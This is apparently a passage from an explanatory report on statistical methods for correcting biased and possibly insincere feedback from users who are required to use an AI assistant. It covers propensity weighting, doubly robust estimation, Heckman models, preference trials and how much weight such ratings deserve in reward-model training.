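When dissatisfied users are afraid to complain, the weights make the score less accurate, raising it from 75% to 90%. These users now have a 1% chance of leaving a rating, so the correct calculation is 4 / 0.01 = 400. A developer who measured propensities before a mandate, or among the public, could easily use the wrong probability.

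For willing users, 86% is correct for the 700 who stayed. To recover the opinions of all 1,000, the developer must also account for the chance of staying. Only a quarter of the dissatisfied users stayed, so the propensity of a thumbs-down was 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015, and the 6 thumbs-down represent 6 / 0.015 = 400 dissatisfied users. If every dissatisfied user had left, the method could not have recovered their opinions, because there would have been no thumbs-down to weight.

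Weighting doesn't correct false ratings. Half of the 24 thumbs-up came from dissatisfied users, and the weights count each of them as 50 satisfied ones. A developer could tell from the estimated total of 1,400 users that something is wrong, but only if they knew the actual rating rates, not just that dissatisfied users rate three times as often. Even if the developer could weight every rater using the rating rate that matched their real opinion, the score would be 80%. That is the share of users who would press thumbs-up if everyone rated, and it still overstates satisfaction by 20 points.

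### What weighting achieved in recommender systems

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this approach to recommender systems. They wanted to know how far a model's predicted ratings were from people's real opinions of every item, including the items they hadn't rated. Their estimate is

average error = (1 / number of user–item pairs) × sum over rated pairs of (error / propensity)

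The estimate is right on average if the propensities are correct and every pair had some chance of being rated. Developers can also train a model to minimise this weighted error. They could train a reward model the same way, dividing each rating's loss by its propensity. This would matter most where propensities differ between answers to the same request, because a shift that affects all those answers equally doesn't change their ranking.

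To test the estimate, Schnabel and colleagues filled in the missing ratings in a film dataset and treated the complete set as true, then revealed about 5% of the ratings, favouring high ones. One set of predictions was wrong by 0.102 stars on average and another by 0.026. Measured on the revealed ratings alone, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173 stars respectively, so a developer relying on those ratings would have picked the worse set. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

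In that test the researchers knew the propensities because they had set them. For the Yahoo radio data they had to estimate them, using Bayes' rule:

P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

Ordinary ratings supply both terms in the numerator but not the denominator, which is how common an opinion of r stars is across all songs. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the denominator from 5% of the ratings that listeners had given to randomly chosen songs, or about 2,700 ratings. On the remaining ratings of random songs, weighting cut the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99.

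They also built a simulated shop with 300 coats and asked 290 online workers to find the one they most wanted. Each worker rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. This time the researchers estimated propensities from characteristics of the workers and coats, such as age group and colour, without using random ratings. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09, though there was also less bias to remove.

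The correction depends heavily on the small random sample. Saito (2019), in *Offline Recommender Learning Meets Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, repeated the Yahoo test with propensities estimated only from the ratings people had chosen to give. The error was 1.83 without correction, 1.73 with the best weights based on those propensities, and 1.02 with propensities estimated from random ratings.

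A developer with captive users would need a similar sample of those users' honest opinions about randomly chosen answers. Ratings from paid annotators would be a poor substitute unless annotators and employees agreed about the answers. An employee who expects a manager to see her ratings may be no more honest about a random answer than about one she chose to rate.

Saito also proposed a method that doesn't use propensities. It penalises a set of predictions if some rival set could agree with it closely on the rated items but differ widely on a random sample of all items. Its error on the Yahoo data was 1.29, lower than for weighting without random ratings but higher than for weighting with them. The method can also be used when some ratings could never have occurred, such as men's ratings of women's coats in the coat data. But it treats the observed ratings as true.

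### Adding a prediction for the silent users

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a prediction of what each person thinks. The developer begins with the predictions for everybody, then uses the actual ratings to correct their average error:

estimate = average over all users of [prediction + (rating − prediction) / propensity]

The second term applies only to people who rated. Suppose a developer predicts that each of the 1,000 captive users has a 70% chance of being satisfied. Each thumbs-up contributes (1 − 0.7) / 0.02 = 15, and each thumbs-down contributes (0 − 0.7) / 0.06 ≈ −11.7. The contributions from the 36 ratings add up to −100, or −0.10 per user, so the estimate falls from 70% to the correct 60%.

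The method is called doubly robust because only one of its two parts, the predictions or the propensities, has to be right. Here the prediction was poor but the propensities were correct. If the predictions had been perfect, there would have been no errors to weight, and wrong propensities would not have changed the estimate. But if the developer had predicted 70% for everyone and assumed that everyone had a 3.6% chance of leaving a rating, the estimate would have been 33%, the same as the raw score.

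In practice, the predictions usually come from a model trained on the people who rated. If users who don't rate think differently, both parts of the estimate can be wrong at once. In Saito's test without random ratings, doubly robust estimation had an error of 1.85, slightly worse than with no correction.

*StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022) proved that very small propensities also make both weighting and doubly robust estimation unreliable. If dissatisfied captive users rate with probability 1%, each thumbs-down counts as 100 people. We would expect four thumbs-down, but two or six would be unsurprising, and the weighted estimate of satisfaction would then be 75% or 50% respectively.

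Li and colleagues reduced this instability by dividing by the sum of the weights, so that no rating's weight could exceed 1, and by adjusting the propensities to keep the double protection. On the Yahoo data, they measured how often a standard model ranked a song someone liked above one they didn't. It did so 67.2% of the time without correction, 67.4% with weighting, 68.7% with doubly robust estimation and 69.5% with their version. The gains were modest, and on the coat data, ordinary doubly robust estimation made two of the three models they tested slightly worse by the same measure.

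None of these methods corrects false ratings. If half of the dissatisfied raters press thumbs-up, even perfect predictions of what people would click would again give 80%.

### What can a developer learn from copied answers?

The methods so far use explicit ratings. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to train a reward model from implicit feedback, using copied answers as their main example. They assume that a user who copies an answer liked it. If the user doesn't copy it, the answer may have been bad, or the user may have liked it but had no reason to copy it, as often happens in casual conversation.

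They divide every answer into one of four groups, of which the developer can observe only the first.

| Group | Satisfied? | Would copy a good answer? | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

One model estimates the chance Y that a user is satisfied with an answer, and another estimates the chance T that the user is active. If nobody copied the answer, the chance that the user was satisfied anyway is

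P(satisfied | not copied) = Y(1 − T) / (1 − YT)

For example, if Y is 60% and T is 50%, the chance is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. Training then treats the uncopied answer as 43% of a positive example and 57% of a negative one. The procedure recalculates the group probabilities using the new estimates of Y and T, then repeats the training.

Wang and colleagues proved that this gives an unbiased training loss if the group probabilities are right. But it's hard to see how the method could get them right from copies alone. The chance that a user copies an answer is Y × T, so an answer that satisfies 60% of users, half of whom are active, gets copied as often as one that satisfies 30% of users, all of whom are active. To tell these two answers apart, the method needs something else, such as patterns in the text that the two models happen to learn differently.

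The method nevertheless worked well in simulations. The researchers hid many of the positive ratings in three datasets with known ratings. On a safety dataset, their reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated every uncopied answer as bad and 75% for the best of the other methods. On UltraFeedback, a set of AI answers scored by GPT-4, the figures were 52%, 15% and 48%, in the same order. A 7-billion-parameter assistant scored 93% on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, when trained with their safety reward model, and 84% when trained with the one from the simplest method.

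According to the paper's appendix, though, the chance that a simulated user acted depended on whether the answer was good, not on what the request was about. Captivity would probably make that chance vary between requests. Employees might copy almost every answer about expense claims, because the form needs some text, and almost no answers to casual questions.

Compulsory copying also breaks the assumption that people copy only what they like. The method puts every copied answer in the positive and active group with certainty, so it would count mediocre text that hurried employees had to copy as text they liked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave mistaken positive feedback, such as misclicks, to future work.

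### Using assumptions about how people rate

Morandi and Viswanathan return to the problem that a developer who collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down has two counts but three unknowns. They supply the missing information as a prior, a statement of what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Their method groups conversations by topic and estimates satisfaction and response rates within each topic. In the version with informed priors, they assume that satisfied users probably respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with plenty of room for either figure to be wrong. They assume almost nothing about the satisfaction rate.

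They tested this on UltraFeedback by simulating users who responded more often to bad answers. The table shows the error in each method's estimate, in percentage points, depending on how much more likely dissatisfied users could be to respond.

| Maximum response ratio | No correction | Weighting by topic | Weak priors | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
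| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the uncorrected error as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points. Informed priors kept the error between 4 and 13 points throughout, a large improvement wherever the bias was substantial. When there was no such bias, they made the estimate worse by correcting for a difference that didn't exist. Weighting by topic helped only a little because it gave satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic the same propensity.

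At the 10-to-1 setting, the four versions without informed priors missed the true satisfaction rate by 22 to 33 points. They failed because many combinations of satisfaction and response rates fit the same counts, as in the earlier example of 12 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down. A weak prior hardly favours one combination over another, so the estimate depends on incidental choices in the model. One version estimated satisfaction at 85% and another at 30%, when the true rate was 62%.

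The informed priors had advantages in this test that they might not have in a real product. The simulation drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from 2% to 12%, so their average matched the prior's 7%. About 17% of answers received feedback, far more than most assistants get. The 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations, but they were typically about 40 points wide.

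Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers set the priors from their own feedback counts, using a shortcut. The developer doubles the share of conversations with a thumbs-up to get satisfied users' response rate, and divides thumbs-down by thumbs-up to get the response ratio. For 12 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down from 1,000 users, this gives 2.4% and a ratio of 2. But the shortcut assumes that half of the users are satisfied, so whatever the counts, the values it gives fit them only at 50% satisfaction. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this isn't circular, because the priors are wide enough to allow for other levels. That is a fair defence of the intervals, but an estimate near 50% is still weak evidence that about half of the users are satisfied.

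Morandi and Viswanathan also expect the priors to remain valid across new versions of an assistant as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. But a mandate could change how people use the same buttons. Suppose a developer accepts the range they cite, in which dissatisfied users respond 1.5 to 6 times as often as satisfied ones. With unchanged rating habits, the counts of 12 positive and 24 negative ratings imply satisfaction between 43% and 75%, which includes the true 60%. If dissatisfied users fear complaining, the counts of 12 and 4 imply satisfaction between 82% and 95%, a narrower range that excludes the true figure.

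Trying a range of propensities is still better than trusting one value. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an earlier method that does this for recommenders by limiting how far the true propensities can be from the estimated ones. For captive users, the range would at least have to allow for dissatisfied people responding less often than satisfied ones.

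### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed another classic correction in 1979. It uses two equations, one for whether a person responds and one for what they think:

a person rates if a·z + v > 0

opinion = b·x + u

Here, z stands for measured things that affect whether someone rates, x for measured things that affect their opinion, and v and u for everything unmeasured. If a bad mood makes people both more critical and more likely to rate, v and u are correlated, and an analysis of the ratings alone will be biased. Heckman's method estimates each person's chance of rating from the first equation, then uses that estimate to correct the second.

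The standard version assumes that v and u follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. To be reliable, it also needs a variable that affects whether people rate but not what they think, and the size of the feedback button might qualify. Without one, the correction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution, which the developer can't check for people who never rate.

Captivity makes a suitable variable harder to find. A reminder from an employer would increase the number of ratings, but employees might also take it as a hint to be positive. Like the other methods, Heckman's model assumes that people who rate say what they think.

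### Correcting false ratings

A few methods drop that assumption. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, correct for selection and false ratings together. Let f be the chance that a dissatisfied rater presses thumbs-up, g the chance that a satisfied rater presses thumbs-down, and p the share of raters who are really satisfied. Then

observed share of thumbs-up = (1 − f − g) × p + f

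In the example where half of the dissatisfied raters press thumbs-up, f is 0.5, g is 0 and the observed share is 24 out of 36. Solving the equation gives p = 1/3, or 12 satisfied and 24 dissatisfied raters. Inverse-propensity weighting then converts these counts to 600 and 400, so the developer recovers the true satisfaction rate of 60%.

However, the developer has to know f quite precisely. The estimate becomes 71% if they assume that 40% of dissatisfied raters press thumbs-up, and 38% if they assume that 60% do.

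Li and colleagues propose a way to estimate these rates from the data. They assume that the cases include at least one that the user certainly dislikes and one that the user certainly likes, though nobody has to know in advance which ones these are. In the first, every thumbs-up must be false, so the lowest predicted chance of a thumbs-up equals f. In the second, every thumbs-down must be false, so the highest predicted chance of a thumbs-up equals 1 − g.

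This could work for an assistant used at the office. If employees approve even blank or garbled answers half the time, the developer has good reason to distrust their other thumbs-up. But the method assumes that f is the same for every user and answer. An employee might feel safe pressing thumbs-down on garbled text, because no manager could defend it, but still give a thumbs-up to a mediocre answer. A developer judging by the garbled answers would then overestimate how honest her ratings are. New employees may also be more cautious than colleagues with secure jobs.

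Researchers have begun to apply the same combination to language models. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on user feedback, using a loss that allows for wrong labels and weights that allow for selection. They report improvements of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety tests after using it to train assistants. But *CausalRM* treats wrong labels as annotation errors, whereas an employee protecting her job mislabels on purpose. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback* criticises existing methods for often assuming that errors are equally common everywhere, the assumption captivity seems most likely to break.

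*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) makes the correction later, while the assistant is learning from its rewards. It estimates how often the reward is flipped from good to bad or the reverse, and adjusts the training to compensate. This improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths tasks. A developer can count the reward model's mistakes on maths problems by checking the answers, but has no comparable way to check whether a thumbs-up was sincere.

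### Which assumptions does captivity break?

The table compares what each method would require from a developer with captive users.

| Method | What the developer must know or assume about who responds | Does it take ratings as truthful? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weighting | The propensity of every rating, none of them zero | Yes |
| Doubly robust estimation | Either the propensities or good predictions for silent users | Yes |
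| Saito's method | No propensities, but rated items must be informative about the rest | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues' method for copied answers | Given the text, the chance of acting doesn't depend on satisfaction | Yes |
| Morandi and Viswanathan's informed priors | Typical response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users | Yes |
| Heckman's model | Something that affects responding but not opinion | Yes |
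| Li and colleagues' method | Propensities or good predictions, and the rates of false ratings | No |

Weighting can't represent people who have no chance of rating, but captivity helps here because a mandate gives many reluctant people that chance. At the Chinese medical-device company, for example, the mandate brought in many employees who had previously ignored the assistant. Ratings from such a group could cover opinions that are missing from the public's ratings. Weighting still couldn't represent the employees who never sent a query.

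Even a perfect correction would leave part of the coercion effect. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 employees would be satisfied with an assistant they were free to refuse, but that being forced to use it makes 100 of them dislike it. If the developer knew each employee's propensity to leave a rating, and every rating were honest, the corrected score would be 50%. That is accurate for this office but 10 points too low as a prediction for people who can choose. No reweighting of these employees' ratings could reveal the difference, because none of them was free to refuse.

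## How could developers measure the effect, and how should captive users' feedback count?

No published study appears to compare ratings of the same AI assistant from people who have to use it and people who chose it. The closest work is *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another person. Regardless of their answer, the researchers randomly assigned them an AI or a human partner for five minutes and told them which they had. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6, and the combined analysis covered 944 people.

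Among people who talked to the AI, those who had asked for it were about 0.8 points more satisfied than those who had asked for a human. Yet the AI's replies to the two groups did not differ in empathy, as scored by a language model. The 0.8-point gap is large, given that getting the AI instead of a human raised satisfaction by only 1.2 points among people who wanted the AI.

The gap could reflect selection, because people who asked for a human thought less of AI's emotional support before the conversation began. It could also reflect annoyance at not getting what they asked for. If annoyance were the main cause, people who wanted the AI and got a human should have marked the human down too, but they rated human partners about as highly as people who had requested one did. This points towards selection, but only weakly, because people who had asked for a human found their partners less supportive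 than they expected, which could have hidden an effect, and because nobody's job depended on the conversation.

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes the closest workplace case. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences for Microsoft's assistant to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff, then asked both groups to keep a diary. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. But the evaluation mentions no duty to use Copilot, so the randomly selected staff were not captive. They also supplied only about 54 of the 300 diaries, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

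### An experiment that would separate selection from coercion

To separate the two effects, researchers need to know what people would have chosen. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) describe a suitable design in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*. They wanted to know whether partisan news affects its usual audience differently from people who would never watch it, so they asked 3,023 Americans which of several television programmes they would watch. After some unrelated questions, they assigned some participants a programme at random and let the others choose.

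An employer could do the same with an assistant by first asking employees whether they would choose to use it, then randomly requiring it for one group, forbidding it for another and letting a third choose. This three-group version is called a doubly randomized preference trial. According to *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?*, it can separate the average effect on everyone from the effect on people who take up the treatment.

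Suppose half of the employees say they would use the assistant, and everyone in the free-choice group does what they said. The researchers ask every user to rate the same number of answers, and they count the expense claims each group completes correctly.

| Group | Thumbs-up, said yes | Thumbs-up, said no | Thumbs-up, all users | Correct claims, said yes | Correct claims, said no | Correct claims, everyone |
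|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 75% | 35% | 55% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Free choice | 80% | Don't use it | 80% | 70% | 52% | 61% |
| Forbidden | – | – | – | 54% | 52% | 53% |

The required group's score is 25 points below the free-choice group's. Employees who said yes to using the assistant approve 75% of its answers when they have to use it and 80% when they choose to, so coercion accounts for 5 points. The other 20 points are there because the required group includes people who would have said no.

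The experiment can't show how much of those people's low approval is due to coercion, because they never use the assistant freely. Researchers could ask the refusers in the free-choice group to rate some answers, but judging an answer to someone else's question is different from depending on an answer yourself.

The forbidden group shows how well employees do without the assistant. With it, the share of claims completed correctly is 16 percentage points higher among employees who said yes and 2 points lower among those who said no. The second group's low ratings therefore have some basis in their results. Without the forbidden group for comparison, a developer might have attributed those ratings to resentment.

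Researchers can also calculate the two effects on claims without relying on what people said they would do. Gaines and Kuklinski published the method in 2011, and Knox and colleagues derive it again:

effect on people who choose the assistant = (free choice − forbidden) / share who choose it = (61 − 53) / 0.5 = 16

effect on people who refuse it = (required − free choice) / share who refuse it = (60 − 61) / 0.5 = −2

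The first line works because the free-choice and forbidden groups differ only in what the choosers do, and the second because the required and free-choice groups differ only in what the refusers do.

However, the method assumes that the assistant has the same effect on a person whether they chose it or not. A coercion effect breaks that assumption. If being required to use the assistant cut correct claims from 70% to 66% among people who said yes, the required group's average would fall to 58%. The formula would then report an effect of −6 on refusers, wrongly attributing to them the drop among people who said yes. Asking about preferences first lets researchers detect this error by comparing people who said yes across the two groups.

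Those answers may not be reliable. An employee might tell her employer that she would gladly use the assistant, whatever she thinks of it. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend recording what people in the free-choice group do as well as what they said. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) adds that participants lose nothing by answering falsely if their answers don't affect which group they are assigned to. Researchers could give people a somewhat better chance of getting the group they ask for, and then analyse those who said yes separately from those who said no.

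Some employees will also reject their assignment, as about two-fifths of staff effectively did at the company Gong and colleagues studied. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) shows that researchers can still estimate an effect if everyone who rejects their assignment uses the option they said they preferred. But the estimate covers only people who would accept the alternative, so it leaves out the most reluctant.

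The trial would have to be large. It would need about 1,100 people who said yes in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 80% to 75%, if each person gave one rating. Collecting several ratings per person would reduce that number. An employer uneasy about overriding its staff's preferences could randomise only those with no strong preference, a design sometimes used in medicine. As Knox and colleagues point out, the results would then apply only to such people, who are the least likely to feel captive.

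A Chinese online-education company ran most of this experiment with 171 sales workers in 2019, as Cao, Hu and colleagues report in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*. The AI tool matched prospective pupils with teachers for trial lessons. For three weeks, 59 workers had to use it, 53 could not and 59 were free to choose. Requiring the tool didn't noticeably drive people out, since 81% of the required group were still there after the experiment, compared with 80% of the free-choice group.

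The researchers analysed bookings and sales rather than opinions, so the trial provides no evidence about ratings. Asking participants a few questions before and after would have made it a direct test of captivity, although with fewer than 60 people in each group it could have detected only a large effect.

### Cheaper ways to collect better feedback

Most developers will not run a trial like this, but they can at least record whether use was required. Having a company account doesn't reliably show this, because many employees would choose the tool anyway. It is more useful to ask whether the person could have done the task without the assistant. The Department for Business and Trade kept a similar record of who had volunteered, and so found that volunteers were about twice as likely as other staff to return a diary. Such records won't help much, though, where captive and willing users ask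 about entirely different things.

Asking a random sample of users for ratings reduces the influence of people who rate only when delighted or annoyed, but doesn't remove it, because people can ignore the request. The department asked nearly all licence holders for a diary, including those who hadn't used Copilot, and 32% responded. That is far higher than the rate at which most people click thumbs up or down, but worst-case bounds on satisfaction would still be 68 percentage points wide. A developer could narrow those bounds by persistently following up with a small number of non-respondents, which takes less work than chasing everybody.

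Captive users may also need protection from their employer before they will be candid. Fewer than 1% of the department's respondents said they were dissatisfied with Copilot overall. The diaries included a question about each person's role and went to the department's own evaluators, so some staff may have been polite. Respondents were much more critical of Copilot's performance on particular tasks, reporting dissatisfaction with 23% of the 81 uses for slides and 36% of the 14 uses for scheduling. People may find it easier to criticise one result than a tool their employer has paid for, so developers should probably ask about specific answers.

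An outside organisation could collect the ratings and pass on only totals. Almog's freelancers followed the AI's advice more when the evaluator couldn't see them doing so, and reassurance made no difference. This suggests that employers should not be able to see individual ratings, and that a promise not to misuse them may not be enough. With complete anonymity, the developer can no longer link a rating to the answer or check who responded, but a code known only to the outside organisation would preserve the link.

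Side-by-side comparisons can show whether captivity lowers every score or changes which answer people prefer. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) showed participants up to four models' responses to their opening message and asked them to rate each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. If willing users scored two answers 85 and 70 while captive users scored them 55 and 40, the developer would see that captive users rated both answers lower but ranked them the same way. Asking users only to choose between the two answers would have recorded just the ranking. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders require more thought and add noise, and that different people may use the scale differently. A hurried employee might find it easier to choose between two answers.

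Captive users could leave if they had a real option to switch the assistant off. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) notes that operators often let customers choose between a chatbot and a live agent. An employer could stop requiring a random group of staff to use the assistant and count how many keep using it. Cao and colleagues found that workers who had been forced to use the matching tool used it for 15.8 percentage points more of their bookings in the following month than they otherwise would have. Workers whose sales had improved most during the compulsory period tended to use it most afterwards, which suggests that they had learned something about its quality.

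But continued use doesn't prove that an assistant helps. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, and that participants who had to use AI on early tasks were more likely to use it later and less likely to think they would be faster alone. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, talking to the AI made people more likely to choose it next time, even those who had originally asked for a human and so tended to rate it lower. An employer that saw most staff keep the assistant could conclude that they no longer objected to it, but would need other evidence that it helped.

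Outcome measures can supply that evidence. The department observed six employees doing set tasks with Copilot and five without, and a second analyst scored their work without knowing who had used Copilot. The diary study also adjusted people's estimates of time saved. If an employee used Copilot to finish a task in 10 minutes instead of 30, that normally counted as a saving of 20 minutes. If she didn't use the result, or did the task only because she had Copilot, the 10 minutes counted as a loss. The evaluation found small time savings on most tasks but no evidence that they improved productivity, although 72% of respondents were satisfied.

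Outcomes are harder to distort than ratings, but coercion can still affect them if resentful employees put in less effort. Outcomes also reflect the combined work of the employee and the assistant, and are often measured long after the conversation. This makes them useful for deciding whether to release a new version, but much less useful for training a reward model to pick the better of two replies.

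### Should developers discount captive feedback?

Developers might discount captive users' ratings because a reward model is meant to learn which answers are good, and these ratings may also reflect a rule, a quota or a watching manager. The developer usually can't tell how much. If willing users supply plenty of ratings free of those influences, adding captive users' ratings could make the data worse.

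This is most convincing for ratings that express no opinion. If 30% of captive raters click at random, the developer needs about twice as many ratings to detect a difference between two answers, so each captive rating should count about half as much as a careful one, rather than being discarded. Discounting also reduces a bias that captive users share, such as a preference for short answers when they are in a hurry, but doesn't remove it.

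Resentment is a weaker reason to discount captive users' ratings. If it lowers every score equally, these users still rank the answers correctly. Discounting also treats accurate and spiteful complaints alike. In the invented experiment above, the employees who gave the fewest thumbs-up also did slightly worse work with the assistant, so a developer who ignored them would miss a real failure. Willing users' ratings are also biased, by exit selection.

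### Or should it count fully, or even more?

The main practical argument for giving captive users' feedback full weight is that voluntary users' feedback can leave out people who disliked the tool and quit. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, acknowledges that less satisfied users are more likely to have stopped. Voluntary use can also leave out tasks. According to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, before Cao and colleagues' experiment, sales staff used the matching tool for only about 20% of prospective customers and tended to choose those least likely to buy. The company made use compulsory so it could test the tool fairly.

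Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, by one of the researchers, describes a vicious cycle in which workers tried the tool on poor prospects, got poor results and trusted it even less. During the trial, the tool's sales rate was about the same as when workers could choose. Here, evidence from captive users made a product look better, so giving such users full weight doesn't always favour a product's critics.

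Captive users' feedback can stand in for feedback from people who left only where the two groups have similar needs. An accounts clerk who must use an assistant for expenses can't speak for someone who gave up on it because it wrote bad poems. A developer would have to check whether the groups' needs are similar by asking some former users directly.

The argument for giving captive users' feedback extra weight is about fairness. Captive users can voice complaints but can't leave, and if people should have more say in decisions they can't escape, captive users have a claim to more than an equal say. This argument doesn't depend on their ratings being more informative than anyone else's.

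Opponents of giving captive users' ratings extra weight can argue that the employer created the problem, so willing users shouldn't get worse answers to fix it. They would rather let employees opt out. Extra weight would also give captive users more reason to exaggerate. These are good objections to a large bonus. But developers often can't make an employer stop requiring the assistant, and they do control how ratings are counted.

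Developers could resolve part of the dispute by counting people instead of ratings. Counting ratings gives more influence to people who rate often, even if the developer never chose to weight them more heavily. In the earlier example, captive users were only a quarter of all users, but short and thorough answers tied because captive users rated three times as often as willing ones. If each person counted equally, the thorough answer would lead by 67.5% to 57.5%, and captive users would need three times the weight of willing ones to restore the tie.

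### What PRISM shows about choosing whose feedback counts

Kirk and colleagues measured how much the choice of raters matters, using PRISM, a dataset that links the ratings of 1,500 participants born in 75 countries to detailed profiles. In one experiment, they found which of 21 models a group of 100 people rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited others. When the group included only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over, the chosen model tended to suit those left out less well. In the American data, models chosen by a group of 100 white participants seemed to suit the whole population better than those chosen by a representative group, but suited non-white participants worse. Captive users could likewise be served worse if a developer judged a weighting scheme only by its average score.

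Smaller groups were also more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. A developer with few captive users may therefore need to ask a larger share of them for ratings to learn what they want, however much weight it later gives those ratings.

PRISM can't show whether captive users want different things, because its participants were paid volunteers and their profiles don't record whether they had to use an assistant elsewhere. But it does show that no choice of weights will please everybody. Even the most popular model among the Americans was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. Where possible, a developer should use employees' ratings to shape the answers employees get at work, and willing users' ratings to shape the answers people get at home.

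Some defaults have to be shared, and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers no neutral way to set them. Ordinary reward models imitate the Borda count, which is itself a contestable rule. Kirk and colleagues also ask whether some feedback falls outside what is "legitimate", because people can prefer things that harm themselves or others. They recommend disclosing disagreements between people before combining their ratings. For captive users, that would mean publishing their scores separately.

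A developer could go further and refuse to release any version that makes captive users' scores fall by more than a set amount. This would protect those users without requiring agreement on exactly how much their feedback should count. But staff at one office could then block a good update by pressing thumbs-down in protest, so the developer would need to check a sudden fall against choices in side-by-side comparisons and the quality of the finished work.
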